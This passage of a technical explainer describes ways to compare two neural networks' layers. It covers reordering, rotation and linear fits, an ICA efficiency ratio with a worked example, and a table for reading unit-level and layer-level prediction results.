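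To compare whole layers, it is useful to fit a reordering, a rotation (with reflections allowed) and an unrestricted linear map to the same data. Each type of map includes the previous one, so the error on the fitting data cannot increase from one to the next. A large drop from reordering to rotation suggests that the networks use different axes. A further drop with a linear map suggests that they scale the same directions differently.

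*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) adds independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for the directions in each network whose activations are as independent of one another as possible. It then calculates how much of the gap between reordering and rotation ICA closes:

$$\text{ICA efficiency}=\frac{\text{error}_{\text{reordering}}-\text{error}_{\text{ICA}}}{\text{error}_{\text{reordering}}-\text{error}_{\text{rotation}}}$$

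With errors of 0.30 for reordering, 0.15 for ICA and 0.10 for rotation, the efficiency is 0.75. A high value means that one can find most of the common axes in each network without using the other as a guide.

The combination of results is more informative than any one of them:

| Single unit | A few units | Whole layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Both networks have a unit for the response |
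| Poor | Good | Good | A small group in the other network shares it |
| Poor | Poor | Good | Many units share it, or the prediction fits chance patterns |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The layer doesn't hold it in linear form, or the fit failed |

The columns refer to predictions of the same unit on held-out data. CKA can't replace the third column, because a few strong directions may dominate the CKA score. An untrained network of the same size is a useful control for that column, since a wide layer of random units can preserve enough of the input to predict many simple responses. When all three predictions are poor, it's worth trying other layers and inputs on which the unit fires more often before concluding that the response is absent.

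If a group of units predicts the response well, the substitution test can also use the group's prediction instead of a single partner's activation.
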